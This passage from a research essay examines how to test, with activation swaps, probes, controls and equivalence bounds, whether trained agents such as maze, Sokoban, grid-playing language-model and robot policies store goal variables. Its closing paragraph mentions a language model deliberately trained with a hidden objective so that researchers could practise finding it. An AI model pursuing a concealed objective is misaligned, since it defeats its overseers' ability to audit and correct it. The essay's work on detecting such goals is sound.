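| First B state after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits produce the expected answer, but the first works only through $u_3$, which is zero on all four natural states. Someone who looked only at the answers would count the first edit as a success and might conclude that the circuit normally uses $u_3$ to recognise A.

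An edit can also have a side effect that shows up only in certain contexts. The researchers extended the circuit with a third answer, "C", and a context value. Normally, the circuit answers C only when the context value exceeds 1. After the edit to the first B state, it answered C when the value exceeded 0.75. Tests with lower values would have shown a clean switch from B to A. Similarly, an edit might redirect an agent on every grid a researcher tries, but make it do something unrelated on a grid with a door.

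One remedy is to penalise unusual states during the search by adding a term to the DAS objective that pulls each edited state towards the average of real states with the intended values of the variables. In the experiment with Alpaca and price ranges, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to real ones without lowering IIA. In a small artificial task, a version of the penalty also helped the learned alignment transfer to classes outside the training set. But the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful differences from real states from harmless ones, and an edited state that is closer to real ones may still activate a hidden pathway.

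Unusual states also affect how researchers choose between explanations. A circuit is a set of connected components thought to perform a task, and researchers often score one by replacing the signals from everything outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size that four automated methods had found in language models. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

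The replacements seem to be part of the cause, because restoring some signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 errors the researchers had selected. In a separate test with hand-altered circuits, the error rate on one task was 4.4% when replacements came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. However, Geng and colleagues also used signals from other prompts to measure which circuit was better, so their standard may favour circuits that tolerate that kind of replacement.

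### Missed variables and invented ones

A flexible search can find variables that a narrow search misses, but it can also report variables that aren't there. Suppose again that half of all networks have a goal variable. In this made-up example, a narrow search detects the variable in 50% of the networks that have one and reports one in 5% of those that don't. For a flexible search, the figures are 95% and 80%.

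| Search | Probability of a goal after a success | Probability of a goal after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 91% | 34% |
| Flexible | 54% | 20% |

We learn little when a flexible search succeeds, and more when it fails. A researcher who keeps widening the search until something works, then reports only the final success, has given very weak evidence for a goal.

Interpreting a success requires an estimate of how often the search succeeds when there is nothing to find. Running the same search on untrained networks gives such an estimate, and would have revealed the problem with the most complex maps in the Pythia experiment. But an untrained network is an imperfect substitute for a trained network without a goal. A trained agent may represent the positions of the key and the coin, and a flexible map could compute from these a target that the agent never computes. Untrained networks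 would then make the search look more reliable than it is. They can also make it look less reliable, since the smallest trained Pythia models were harder to fit than their untrained versions. It would help to include networks trained on a related task that doesn't need the variable.

Held-out tasks help detect maps that memorise. For an agent, the test grids should have new objects and layouts, not just new arrangements of the old ones. The name-order map failed when tested on new names. But Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction passed a test with new names and templates, because a dormant pathway can work for any name. Comparing the edit with a swap of the whole state catches dormant pathways and requires no training. If editing a subspace redirects the agent but swapping the whole state at the same site doesn't, the edit's success is poor evidence that the agent uses the subspace, unless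 the swap also changed something else that should have stayed fixed.

Limiting the map's complexity reduces the risk of finding variables that are not there, but the map doesn't have to be a rotation. The onion edit of Csordás and colleagues is non-linear, but it has far less freedom than a general reversible network because it assumes one specific encoding. A researcher who suspects a non-linear goal variable can propose a specific form for it and test that form on untrained networks before trying a map that could fit almost anything.

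## What would support a claim that the goal is absent

Anyone who doubts a null result can say that the edit used the wrong axes. Copying the entire activation state rules this explanation out.

### Copying the whole state

Let a variable $V$ be any function of the state at some site, so that $V = g(h)$. When a researcher replaces $h_{\text{base}}$ with $h_{\text{source}}$, the value of $V$ becomes $g(h_{\text{source}})$, whatever $g$ is. The axes make no difference. If $R$ is any reversible change of coordinates, copying all the new coordinates and converting back gives

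$$R^{-1}(R(h_{\text{source}})) = h_{\text{source}}.$$

In the toy network, copying a single coordinate from (−1, −1) into (4, 2) gives a different state in each basis, but copying both coordinates gives (−1, −1) in both bases. Since $R$ doesn't have to be a rotation, the same argument applies to overlapping features and non-linear encodings such as onions. The choice of basis, dictionary or alignment map therefore can't explain why a whole-state swap has no effect.

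Even if swapping the whole state at a site has no effect, a narrower edit there may have one, as edits along some learned directions do. So *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports a whole-state swap next to each narrower one as a reference rather than an upper bound.

To see what the swap leaves open, suppose an agent reads either "fetch the key" or "fetch the coin" and then writes its moves one at a time. It first walks five squares down a corridor to a fork, with the key on the left and the coin on the right. To test whether the agent stores its target while it walks, a researcher runs it on the same grid with each instruction. She then copies the entire state at one layer and one corridor move from the coin run into the key run. The agent still turns left, toward the key.

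The agent may have other copies of the target. The swap did not change the other layers, the other four moves or the instruction. The code-writing model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied repeatedly rereads the task description to decide what to do next. When they replaced the stored information that later tokens read from the description, the model switched to the other task's next sub-task in about 94% of cases. The next sub-task was also readable up to three tokens before the model began to carry it out, so the information was in at least two places. An agent like this could read "key" again at the fork, even after the researcher's swap in the corridor.

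The natural response is to swap more sites at once, but this helps only up to a point. Swapping the instruction, the corridor and the fork together just reproduces the coin run. The agent will turn right, which shows only that the instruction matters.

A swap can also make two changes that cancel out. Suppose the copied state holds both the target and a map of the grid. The agent is seeking a key on its left, and the copied state comes from a run where the target was a coin on the left. The swap changes the agent's target to the coin, but also changes its map to show the coin on the left, so the agent still turns left even though its goal has changed. Using the same grid for both runs prevents this. Large swaps are especially prone to such side effects. In *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of language models that process speech, swapping the state at the answer position shifted the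 answer in the expected direction, but swapping the states at all positions sometimes shifted it the opposite way.

### What different patterns of null results suggest

A single null result has many possible explanations, but a combination of results can narrow them down.

| Result | What to suspect | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a unit or direction does nothing, but a whole-state swap at the same site works | The basis | Learn a subspace at that site |
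| Whole-state swaps do nothing at single sites, but work across several sites | Spread or redundancy | Look for the smallest set of sites that works |
| Every edit does nothing, but a probe succeeds | The information is present, but its use is unproven | Check what else the probe could be reading, and edit sites further downstream |
| Every edit does nothing, although changing the input changes the behaviour | The experiment | Run a swap that has to work |

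An edit should count as working only if it redirects the agent to the source's target, not just if it changes the agent's move. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a whole-state swap that sometimes redirected the agent changed its move in 25% of cases. Skipping part of one layer changed the move in up to 29.2%. Counting every changed move as a success would have made damaging the network look more effective than copying the right state.

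The grid agent fits the second row, since copying any single layer never changed its move but copying all of them did. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) reports a milder version of the same pattern in an image classifier. Removing one of its six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average. Removing all six lowered it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate losses.

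*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a study of small networks trained on nested brackets, is an example of the third row. A probe estimated nesting depth at the current position with a correlation of 0.67 on ordinary sequences, but removing the probe's directions didn't reduce accuracy on harder sequences. The paper concludes that the model encodes depth but doesn't use it for prediction. This may well be right, but the ablation removed only the directions a probe had picked out, and a probe can miss the directions the model uses. It would be safer to conclude that depth is present but hasn't been shown to be used.

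The fourth row needs a different response because something inside the network must carry the difference between the two inputs. In a standard transformer, the later layers receive only what the earlier ones pass on. So if the researcher copies one layer's state from the source run at every token position, including the current one, the agent must make the same next move as in the source run. If it doesn't, the code has a bug. This check takes almost no effort and requires no theory of where the goal is.

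The same reasoning limits what a researcher can conclude from a negative finding. If the instruction changes where the agent goes, some states must differ between "key" and "coin", even if they are only the states at the instruction itself. A researcher therefore can't show that no such state exists, only something narrower, such as that the agent doesn't store its target while it is in the corridor.

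### Showing that the method could have found a goal

A positive control tests the method on a case where the right answer is known. For the corridor agent, the researcher could train 20 similar agents whose input loses the instruction as soon as they start walking. If these agents still turn the correct way at the fork, they must have stored the target as they walked. She then runs the same swaps on them. If 18 of the 20 are redirected, the detection rate is about 90%. She needs this rate to work out how far a null result should lower the probability of a goal. With only 20 agents, though, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

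The belief-action study had no positive control. The researchers knew of no steering direction that worked on their model, which is one reason for their cautious conclusion. However, when they added a sentence saying that some other move was correct, the model switched to that move in 62.5% of cases even when it had been at least 95% sure of its own. This rules out the explanation that the move was too firmly fixed to change, but it doesn't show that their edits could have changed it.

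A cheaper kind of control adds an artificial signal to a network's states and checks whether the method detects it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* did this for a probe that tried to read a model's final answer while the model was still discussing other candidates. The probe was right 22.1% of the time, with chance at 18.6%. The researchers then added a pattern standing for the right answer to each state, at several strengths:

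| Strength of the added signal | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| One thirtieth | 24.9% |
| One tenth | 31.7% |
| Full | 97.5% |

So if the model had stored its answer in this form at even a thirtieth of full strength, the probe would probably have done slightly better than it did. This is more informative than reporting only that the probe failed. But the model might store its answer in a different form that the probe could miss. The trained corridor agents have the same weakness, since they may store their target in a simpler way than the agent under study.

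A control can also show that an experiment isn't worth interpreting. When the researchers tried a similar test on exam questions, the probe could not reliably find the signal they had added, so they recorded the attempt as uninformative. They changed how they represented the options, and the probe then found a signal at one tenth strength 88.2% of the time. They looked at the unaltered states only after that, and there the probe scored 26.6% against a chance level of 25%. They had planned to call this outcome "No Early Belief" but renamed it "Final-Answer Signal Not Detected" because the first name implied they had evidence of absence.

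#### Sources that differ in the goal

Like distributed alignment search, a whole-state swap can test a variable only if its value differs between the source and base inputs. Ideally, the two inputs differ only in that variable. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* describes this as the standard requirement for such tests.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, replacing the model's whole state with one from another point in the same run usually changed the candidate that the model mentioned next but almost never its final answer. Both states led to the same final answer, so if the model had a variable for that answer with the same value at both points, the swap would have replaced the value with itself. The experiment was well suited to finding a variable for the next mention, but it could hardly have found one for the final answer. In the corridor experiment, the two runs have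 the same grid but different instructions, so swapping states does change the target if the state contains it.

#### Random edits of the same size

Random edits show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the network at all. Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its average, which adds some change $\Delta$ to the running state. For comparison, they added the same numbers in a shuffled order, so the change had the same size and entered at the same place but was unrelated to what the block computed. For the block that looked most important, accuracy fell by 1.13 points when they replaced its output with the average and by 1.29 points when they added the shuffled change. The block looked important because of its position in the network, where the shuffled change did similar damage.

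When an edit has no effect, comparing it with random edits of the same size can help explain why. If those do nothing either, the edit may have been too small to test anything. In the bracket networks, removing a few directions that encode the distance between brackets had almost no effect, but removing the same number of random directions substantially reduced accuracy. Removing that many directions can evidently cause measurable damage, so the null result for distance is more convincing than it would be without the comparison.

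Researchers can also test the code by replacing a state with itself, which should change nothing. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) used both controls. It also chose its layers on 128 calibration questions and ran the main test on 512 others. This separation helps support a negative finding because researchers can test the edit at a promising site without using the final results to choose it.

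### Deciding in advance what counts as no effect

An experiment can show that an effect is smaller than some threshold, but not that it is exactly zero. The researcher should choose the threshold before seeing the results.

Suppose the researcher decides that she cares about any swap that changes the agent's turn at the fork by at least 5 percentage points more often than a random edit does. She then computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −5 and 5, she can conclude that the effect is smaller than 5 points. (This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end.)

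| Interval, in percentage points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1 to 3 | Any effect is smaller than 5 points |
| 1 to 4 | There is an effect, but it is smaller than 5 points |
| −2 to 9 | No effect detected, but it could be as large as 9 points |

In an ordinary significance test, the first and last results are both "not significant", although only the first is evidence of absence. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a study of robot control, makes this distinction by reporting results like the last one as "no difference detected", never as equivalence. The opposite mistake happens with very large samples. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, an effect far too small to matter would still be statistically significant.

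Some studies compute the tightest bound their data support instead of choosing one beforehand. This bound shows which effects the data rule out. But as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains, it doesn't show that the remaining effects are too small to matter. One of the paper's experiments could only rule out effects larger than 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper calls that result inconclusive rather than null.

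*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* applies this rule strictly to its whole-state swap. The final answer changed in about two of 397 swaps, compared with about one without a swap. At 95% confidence, this means the swap changes fewer than about 1.6% of answers. The researchers declined to say that the final answer is insensitive to the swapped state, because they had not fixed a bound before the experiment. This may have been overcautious, since almost any reasonable bound would have been above 1.6%. But even a tight bound wouldn't have helped much, because the swap probably never changed the variable in question.

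#### Choosing the bound

Kousar and Zia chose their bound after a pilot and before their main runs. They tested whether removing a block does more damage than a shuffled change of the same size. They set the bound at 0.10 percentage points, partly because two shuffles of the same block typically differed by more than that. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the difference had a 90% interval of −0.044 to 0.016 points, well inside the bound. The same test found clear differences in seven of the 12 layers of another image classifier, DeiT-Small, so it can detect such differences when they exist.

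A sound bound can still mislead, as their other results show. In a third classifier, Swin-T, eight of 12 blocks differed significantly from their shuffled versions, but in opposite directions, so the average difference was only 0.07 points. An average can hide a goal in the same way. In the first classifier, individual blocks did so little damage (0.34 points on average) that they could hardly have exceeded the bound by much. Relative to that damage, the differences were about as large as in Swin-T.

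The bound on a goal variable's effect should apply to swaps at many sites together as well as at each site alone. If 24 layers each hold part of the target, swapping any one of them could have an effect of only 4 points, below a bound of 5, even though together they determine where the agent goes.

#### How many runs it takes

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a general method for putting limits on the effect of an intervention. The researcher first specifies three things: the inputs the claim is about, the interventions it is about, and a score between 0 and 1 for each run. To estimate the average score to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at most $\delta$ of being wrong, it is enough to run

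$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

tests. For a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, this is 738 runs. For a margin of 2 points, it is 4,612. If the score is simply whether the agent changed its turn, and it rarely does, far fewer are needed. When none of 300 swaps changes the turn, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

The formula assumes that the researcher chooses $n$ in advance. If she keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good, the interval is too narrow. Asiaee's simplest correction widens the interval so that it stays valid however often she checks. This makes the margin after 738 runs about 11 points instead of 5. A more complicated version adapts to how much the scores vary and needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in his experiments. With either version, she can stop and report a negative finding once the upper limit falls below her bound.

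Asiaee's result applies only to the interventions she specified. In one experiment, a simplified version of a digit classifier agreed with the original 98.4% of the time when each hidden unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim that swaps have no effect is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which swaps.

Asiaee says his method solves only the statistical part of the problem. With a thousand more runs, the researcher could measure the effect of swapping the corridor states more precisely, but she still wouldn't know whether the agent also stores its target somewhere else.

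### Stating the assumptions

Whether a result answers the causal question depends on assumptions that the result doesn't test. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call for interpretability papers to disclose these assumptions. They ask researchers to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and list their assumptions in a numbered section. Researchers should test each main assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it. They should also discuss what would follow if the main assumptions failed. One of the paper's examples is a null result from an ablation, which is evidence of absence only if the ablation removed the whole representation.

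Lin and Liu report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section on such assumptions. This is weak evidence by their own standards, because the people who coded the papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and so could not have found a section in the main text. An audit of ten papers did search the main text and also found none. That is better evidence, although only one person coded the papers and the sample was not random. The recommendation doesn't depend on either count, because a reader who knows that a researcher assumed there were no copies at the instruction can decide whether to believe that assumption.

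A good report of a negative finding for the corridor agent could be quite short. With made-up numbers, it might read:

> We tested whether this agent stores its target, the key or the coin, at the five moves before the fork. In 1,000 pairs of runs on identical grids, we replaced all activations at those moves with those from a run with the other instruction, first in each layer separately and then in all layers together. No swap changed more than 12 of the 1,000 turns, so the rate is below 2% with 95% confidence. We had decided beforehand to count anything below 5% as no effect. The same swaps redirected 18 of 20 agents that we had trained to store a target at these moves, and we assume that our agent would store one in a similar way. We did not edit the instruction, so the agent may still read its target from it at the fork.

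## Edits to goals in a maze-solving network and in language model agents

The corridor agent is invented, but researchers have run similar experiments on trained networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that takes a picture of a maze as input and moves an agent towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

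The network therefore seems to have at least two goals, and features of the maze influence which one it pursues. The researchers used only three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

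A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose high values move with the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes and checked the agent's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the maze they copied from, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

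This is good evidence that the network uses the cheese's location and that these channels carry it. The edit may also have worked in some of the other 60% of cases, since even a perfect edit would leave the move unchanged if both locations were down the same branch or if the agent was heading for the corner anyway. The 11% suggests that the channels carry something besides the location.

The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, at the position corresponding to a square they had chosen. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the cheese. In some mazes the edit had no such effect, just as the agent sometimes ignores real cheese.

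To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and recorded the probability of every move on the direct path there. A path's score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for smaller edits to all 11 channels. If every move on a ten-move path had these probabilities, the agent's chance of walking straight to the target would double, from 1.3% with the channel 55 edit to 2.6% with the edits to all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

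#### Why one channel can be enough

Editing one channel can redirect the agent, even though many others carry the same information, because the edit can be much larger than the channel's normal signal. Suppose that later layers add up the signals for each square, that the agent goes to the square with the highest total, and that each of the 11 channels normally contributes 0.4 at the cheese. Setting one channel to 5.5 at another square would then outweigh the cheese's total of 4.4. The 0.4 is made up, but the 5.5 is the real size of the edit.

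| Edit | Total at the cheese | Total at a new square | Agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 0 | cheese |
| Set one channel to zero | 4.0 | 0 | cheese |
| Copy one channel from a maze with cheese at the new square | 4.0 | 0.4 | cheese |
| Set one activation at the new square to 5.5 | 4.4 | 5.5 | new square |
| Copy all 11 channels from that maze | 0 | 4.4 | new square |

Ablating one channel and copying one channel both give null results, because the other ten still indicate where the cheese is. The edit to 5.5 works because the researcher can choose values that the channel doesn't normally take. The maze in the scored experiments also contained no cheese, so the edit faced even less competing signal from the other channels. A successful edit to one channel therefore shows that later layers respond to that channel, but not that the channel alone carries the location.

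If circuits outside the 11 channels contribute another 5 at the cheese, even copying all 11 channels fails, because the total is 5 at the cheese and only 4.4 at the new square. This may partly explain why the real copying experiment changed only 40% of moves.

By the same reasoning, removing one channel would probably have little effect. The paper's main removal experiment doesn't test this, because it edits the whole layer. Mini and colleagues took the difference between the layer's states with and without the cheese, which they call the cheese vector, and subtracted it at every step. In 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. This shows that the agent's pursuit of the cheese depends on something in the layer, but it doesn't show whether the agent needs those 11 channels.

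### Where the cheese is and whether to seek it

The edit to channel 55 sends the agent to one particular empty square, so it changes the target's location rather than the agent's aim, although Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations. An edit to the aim would determine whether the agent preferred the cheese or the corner, wherever the cheese was.

The cheese vector probably encodes "cheese at this location" rather than how much the agent wants cheese. Subtracting it stops the agent from seeking the cheese, as an edit to the agent's aim would, but in many mazes the agent behaves exactly as if the researchers had hidden the cheese. A vector from one maze also works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position. If the vector encoded how much the agent wants cheese, its effect shouldn't depend so much on where the cheese is.

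The researchers made a similar vector for the corner from the difference between the network's states for the original maze and for a version with a path further into the top right. Adding it drew the agent to the corner. They suggest that the vector raises the priority of going there, which would make it an edit to the aim. But the corner never moves, so a stronger aim and a stronger signal for that location would look the same.

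Each vector also gave a null result in one direction. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it avoid the corner. A researcher who had tried only these two edits could have concluded that the agent pursued neither the cheese nor the corner. A plausible explanation for the cheese result is that the network already detects the cheese clearly, so a stronger signal changes nothing.

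#### An agent with several targets

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, comes closer to editing a goal. It studies a game in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. The researchers put each object in turn at the end of the same T-shaped maze and found that the same channels responded to every object, but at different levels.

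They then added a constant to every number in a layer. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any object, it normally took the blue key 93% of the time. It took the green key 94% of the time when they added 4.8 throughout a late convolutional layer, and the red key 52% of the time when they subtracted 5.8.

This edit moves the state along the direction that gives every neuron equal weight, which is the worst case for single-neuron edits.

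The edit seems to change which object the agent pursues, but this is uncertain. The researchers randomised the objects' positions within the arms of the cross. If each object always stayed in the same arm, an edit that only sent the agent north could look like one that sent it to the green key.

The edit may also work by putting the network in a state like the one it normally reaches after collecting the blue key, when the green key is next. Activations in these layers are strongly negative over places the agent still has to visit and rise towards zero as it collects the objects there, so raising all of them could have a similar effect. In that case the variable tracks progress through the sequence, but it would still be a goal variable by the definition in the first section, because its value determines what the agent heads for next.

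Zero can be a bad value for an ablation. When the researchers set activations to zero over three arms of the maze, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. Someone trying to delete the information about a place this way would instead have replaced it with the value for a place the agent has finished with.

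### Plans in Sokoban agents

Two teams have edited the plans of agents that play Sokoban, a game in which the agent has to push four boxes onto four target squares. Both studied the same type of recurrent network, which has three layers and stores 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Other probes did the same for pushing a box off the square. The researchers then built levels the agent could solve by a short or a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the correct direction where the long route begins. The table shows how often the agent then took the long route to solve the level, compared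 with when they added random vectors of similar size.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These edits changed the agent's plan but not its goal, because an edit counted as a success only if the agent still put every box on a target. The random vectors are a noisy control. For edits to the agent's route, their success rates had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets, so a researcher who tried only one set could have found that random edits nearly always work or never do.

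Probes could read the plan in all three layers, yet editing one layer was enough to change it. Redundancy therefore doesn't always prevent a narrow edit from working. The researchers repeated the edit as the agent moved, and the network's layers feed into one another several times before each move, so the edited layer could pass the new plan on to the others.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan directly from individual channels. For example, a channel for "push right" is active on the squares where the agent will push a box to the right. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying part of a path. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute them from the current picture, the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to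 the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

They also tried to make the agent choose a different next move, and compared editing channels with editing along probe directions:

| What the edit changes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next move | 98.9–99.7% |
| Channels for the paths of boxes | 86.3% |
| Probe directions for the paths of boxes | 82.5% |
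| Channels for the agent's own path | 53.2% |
| Probe directions for the agent's own path | 20.7% |

The native units did better than the probe directions here, so rotation does not always help. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The network's structure may also be part of the reason, because applying several functions to each number separately encourages features to line up with channels. Even so, each direction of movement has several channels, so the plan is not in a single unit.

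The 20.7% is much lower than Bush and colleagues' results for the agent's route, but the tests were very different. Bush and colleagues edited several squares, step after step, in levels with an alternative route. Taufeeque and colleagues made their edits on moves from ordinary play, including many on which the agent was pushing a box, and they say the channels for the agent's own path matter only when it isn't pushing a box. A weak result can therefore come from testing a variable when the network isn't using it.

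#### An aim in the weights

The Sokoban agent may not have a variable for its goal. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network's filters start segments of a path at the boxes and at the targets, then extend them until they meet. Eight other channels mostly carry the locations of targets, along with those of some boxes and the agent. A researcher could perhaps redirect a box by moving a target in those channels, but that would edit a location rather than a goal variable.

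But no activation needs to represent that boxes belong on targets, because the filters that start paths at targets are part of the network's weights, which are the same on every level. A search for an activation that encodes this aim could correctly find nothing, even though it would be natural to say that the agent has the aim. In that case, premise 1 of the argument from a failed edit would be false.

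### The language model on the grid

Narrow edits have worked much less well on GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that Arghal and colleagues used as an agent on a grid. Their non-linear probe decoded a rough map of the grid that typically placed the G within two squares of its real position.

To see whether the agent acts on this map, the researchers compared its moves with the best moves on the decoded grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, so some of the agent's mistakes may come from an inaccurate map. But depending on the grid's size, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded grid were right on the real one. The agent evidently has information that the probe didn't recover, so even a perfect edit to the decoded map might leave that information in place.

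#### Which edits worked

None of the 456 single-layer edits changed the agent's move. The researchers made these edits at layers 7, 15 and 23, on four sets of tokens: the whole grid, only the squares that differed between the two grids, a few formatting tokens just before the model's reasoning, and the same formatting tokens just after it. They then edited all layers together.

The paper's main text says the all-layer edits worked only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer, but the appendix says they were "always effective", without listing the sites or the number of runs. If "always" means all four sites, the appendix contradicts the main text. The two accounts agree if "always" covers only the sites where the main text reports success. In that case, the edit failed at the formatting tokens before the reasoning, which would make sense because the model can attend to the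 grid again after them.

The paper describes the edit as activation patching on the residual stream and doesn't mention selecting neurons or directions. Such patching normally copies the full state at each chosen layer and token, so the choice of basis is unlikely to explain the null results.

#### Copying every layer amounts to changing the prompt

The contrast between editing one layer and editing all layers does not show that the model spreads the information across layers, because the all-layer edits had to work either way.

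In a transformer like this one, a token's state depends only on the token itself and the states of the tokens before it. Suppose two prompts differ only in the squares that hold the A or the G. If a researcher replaces the states of those squares in every layer with their states from the second prompt, all the other tokens compute the same states as they would in the second prompt. The edit is therefore equivalent to typing the second grid, and copying the states of the remaining squares as well makes no difference.

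The model had chosen a best move on both grids of every pair, and no move was best on both, so it should make a different move if it works out its move again after the edit. A different move is a useful check on the code, but it doesn't show where the model stores the location of the G. Copying all layers at the token just before the answer doesn't show this either, because the final state there determines what the model writes next, so the edit just copies the answer.

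The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers kept the reasoning from the first run. If they did, the result would be more interesting, because swapping the grid would be equivalent to showing the model a new grid followed by an argument for the old move. Keeping the old reasoning could also explain the single-layer failures, since the model could read the old move from its own text.

#### What the single-layer failures leave open

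An edit to one layer also affects later layers, which build on the edited state. Replacing the whole grid at layer 7 therefore changes what layers 8 and above compute at those tokens. Any surviving copy of the old location must have reached other tokens before the edited layer, or be in the reasoning text.

At most sites, an edit at layer 23 comes too late to affect the answer. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so layer 23 is either the last or the one before it. An edit to the grid tokens there can influence the answer through at most one more layer, and through none if it changes the last layer's output. The formatting tokens have a similar problem, because the fixed answer format requires the model to produce a few more tokens before it names the move. So perhaps a third of the 456 runs had almost no chance of detecting an effect.

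The runs are probably not independent either. Four sites, three layers and two directions of copying make 24 combinations, and 19 pairs of grids would give exactly 456 runs. If there were only 19 pairs, finding no change in any of them would still be compatible with an edit that works on up to 15% of pairs. To find out whether the information is spread across layers, the researchers would have to copy groups of neighbouring layers, such as 5 to 10, at the grid and at the tokens that follow it.

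All of these edits concern the location of the agent or the G, or the resulting plan. The agent's aim was the same in every run, and the grids with useless keys would be more suitable for studying it. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. But if the agent takes the key in one run and leaves it in another, starting from the same prompt, the states before the reasoning are identical, so copying them from one run to the other would change nothing. The difference must arise during the reasoning, and a researcher would have to look for its source there.

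### Robot control

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (August 2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe at the first language-model layer accurately predicted how much of the task remained (R² = 0.95), which is a measure of progress rather than an aim, location or plan. Replacing "pear" with "apple" in the instruction "put the pear onto the plate" hardly changed the prediction. The probe had apparently learned to recognise how far along the scene looked, whatever the robot's task was.

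They then used this probe's direction to move the model's state forward by 20% of the task. Probes in the later layers showed no change in progress, and the robot's actions didn't match those from the later stage. The researchers conclude that progress is not steerable. A narrower conclusion seems safer, because the edit used one direction at one early layer, and the probe that supplied this direction had not responded to the instruction. The researchers also trained a probe at layer 10 that responded to the instruction, but they didn't use it in the reported steering experiment.

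The experiment also measured only how far the edited actions were from the intended ones, so an edit that does nothing and an edit that makes the robot move randomly can both score badly.

The pear and apple instructions could help test whether an edit changes the robot's goal, because the two runs have the same images and differ only in what the robot should pick up. A good first check would be to copy the whole state at the object's name from the apple run into the pear run, followed by narrower edits in later layers. If the arm then moved to the apple wherever it was on the table, the edit would have changed the goal, whereas if it kept reaching for one spot, the edit would have changed a location.

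### Tasks and trained objectives in language models

An edit can change few neurons and still be spread widely across a network. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) made three language models perform 12 different tasks by editing fewer than 0.1% of their neurons. These edits outperformed ordinary steering vectors and often matched the effect of giving the model ten worked examples.

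The set of edited neurons is tiny, but they are spread across several layers and have their effect together, so a researcher who tested one neuron or one layer at a time could miss them. The variable is something like "which task to perform", which is close to a goal. But the method selects neurons for their effect on behaviour, so a successful edit could work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use to choose its task.

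An objective trained into a model is harder to study than a task in the prompt, which researchers can easily vary. The trained objective may be the same on every input, in which case there is no source run with a different objective. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a language model so that other researchers could practise finding it. Such a model is useful for editing experiments because researchers know that the objective exists and can keep a copy of the model from before the extra training.

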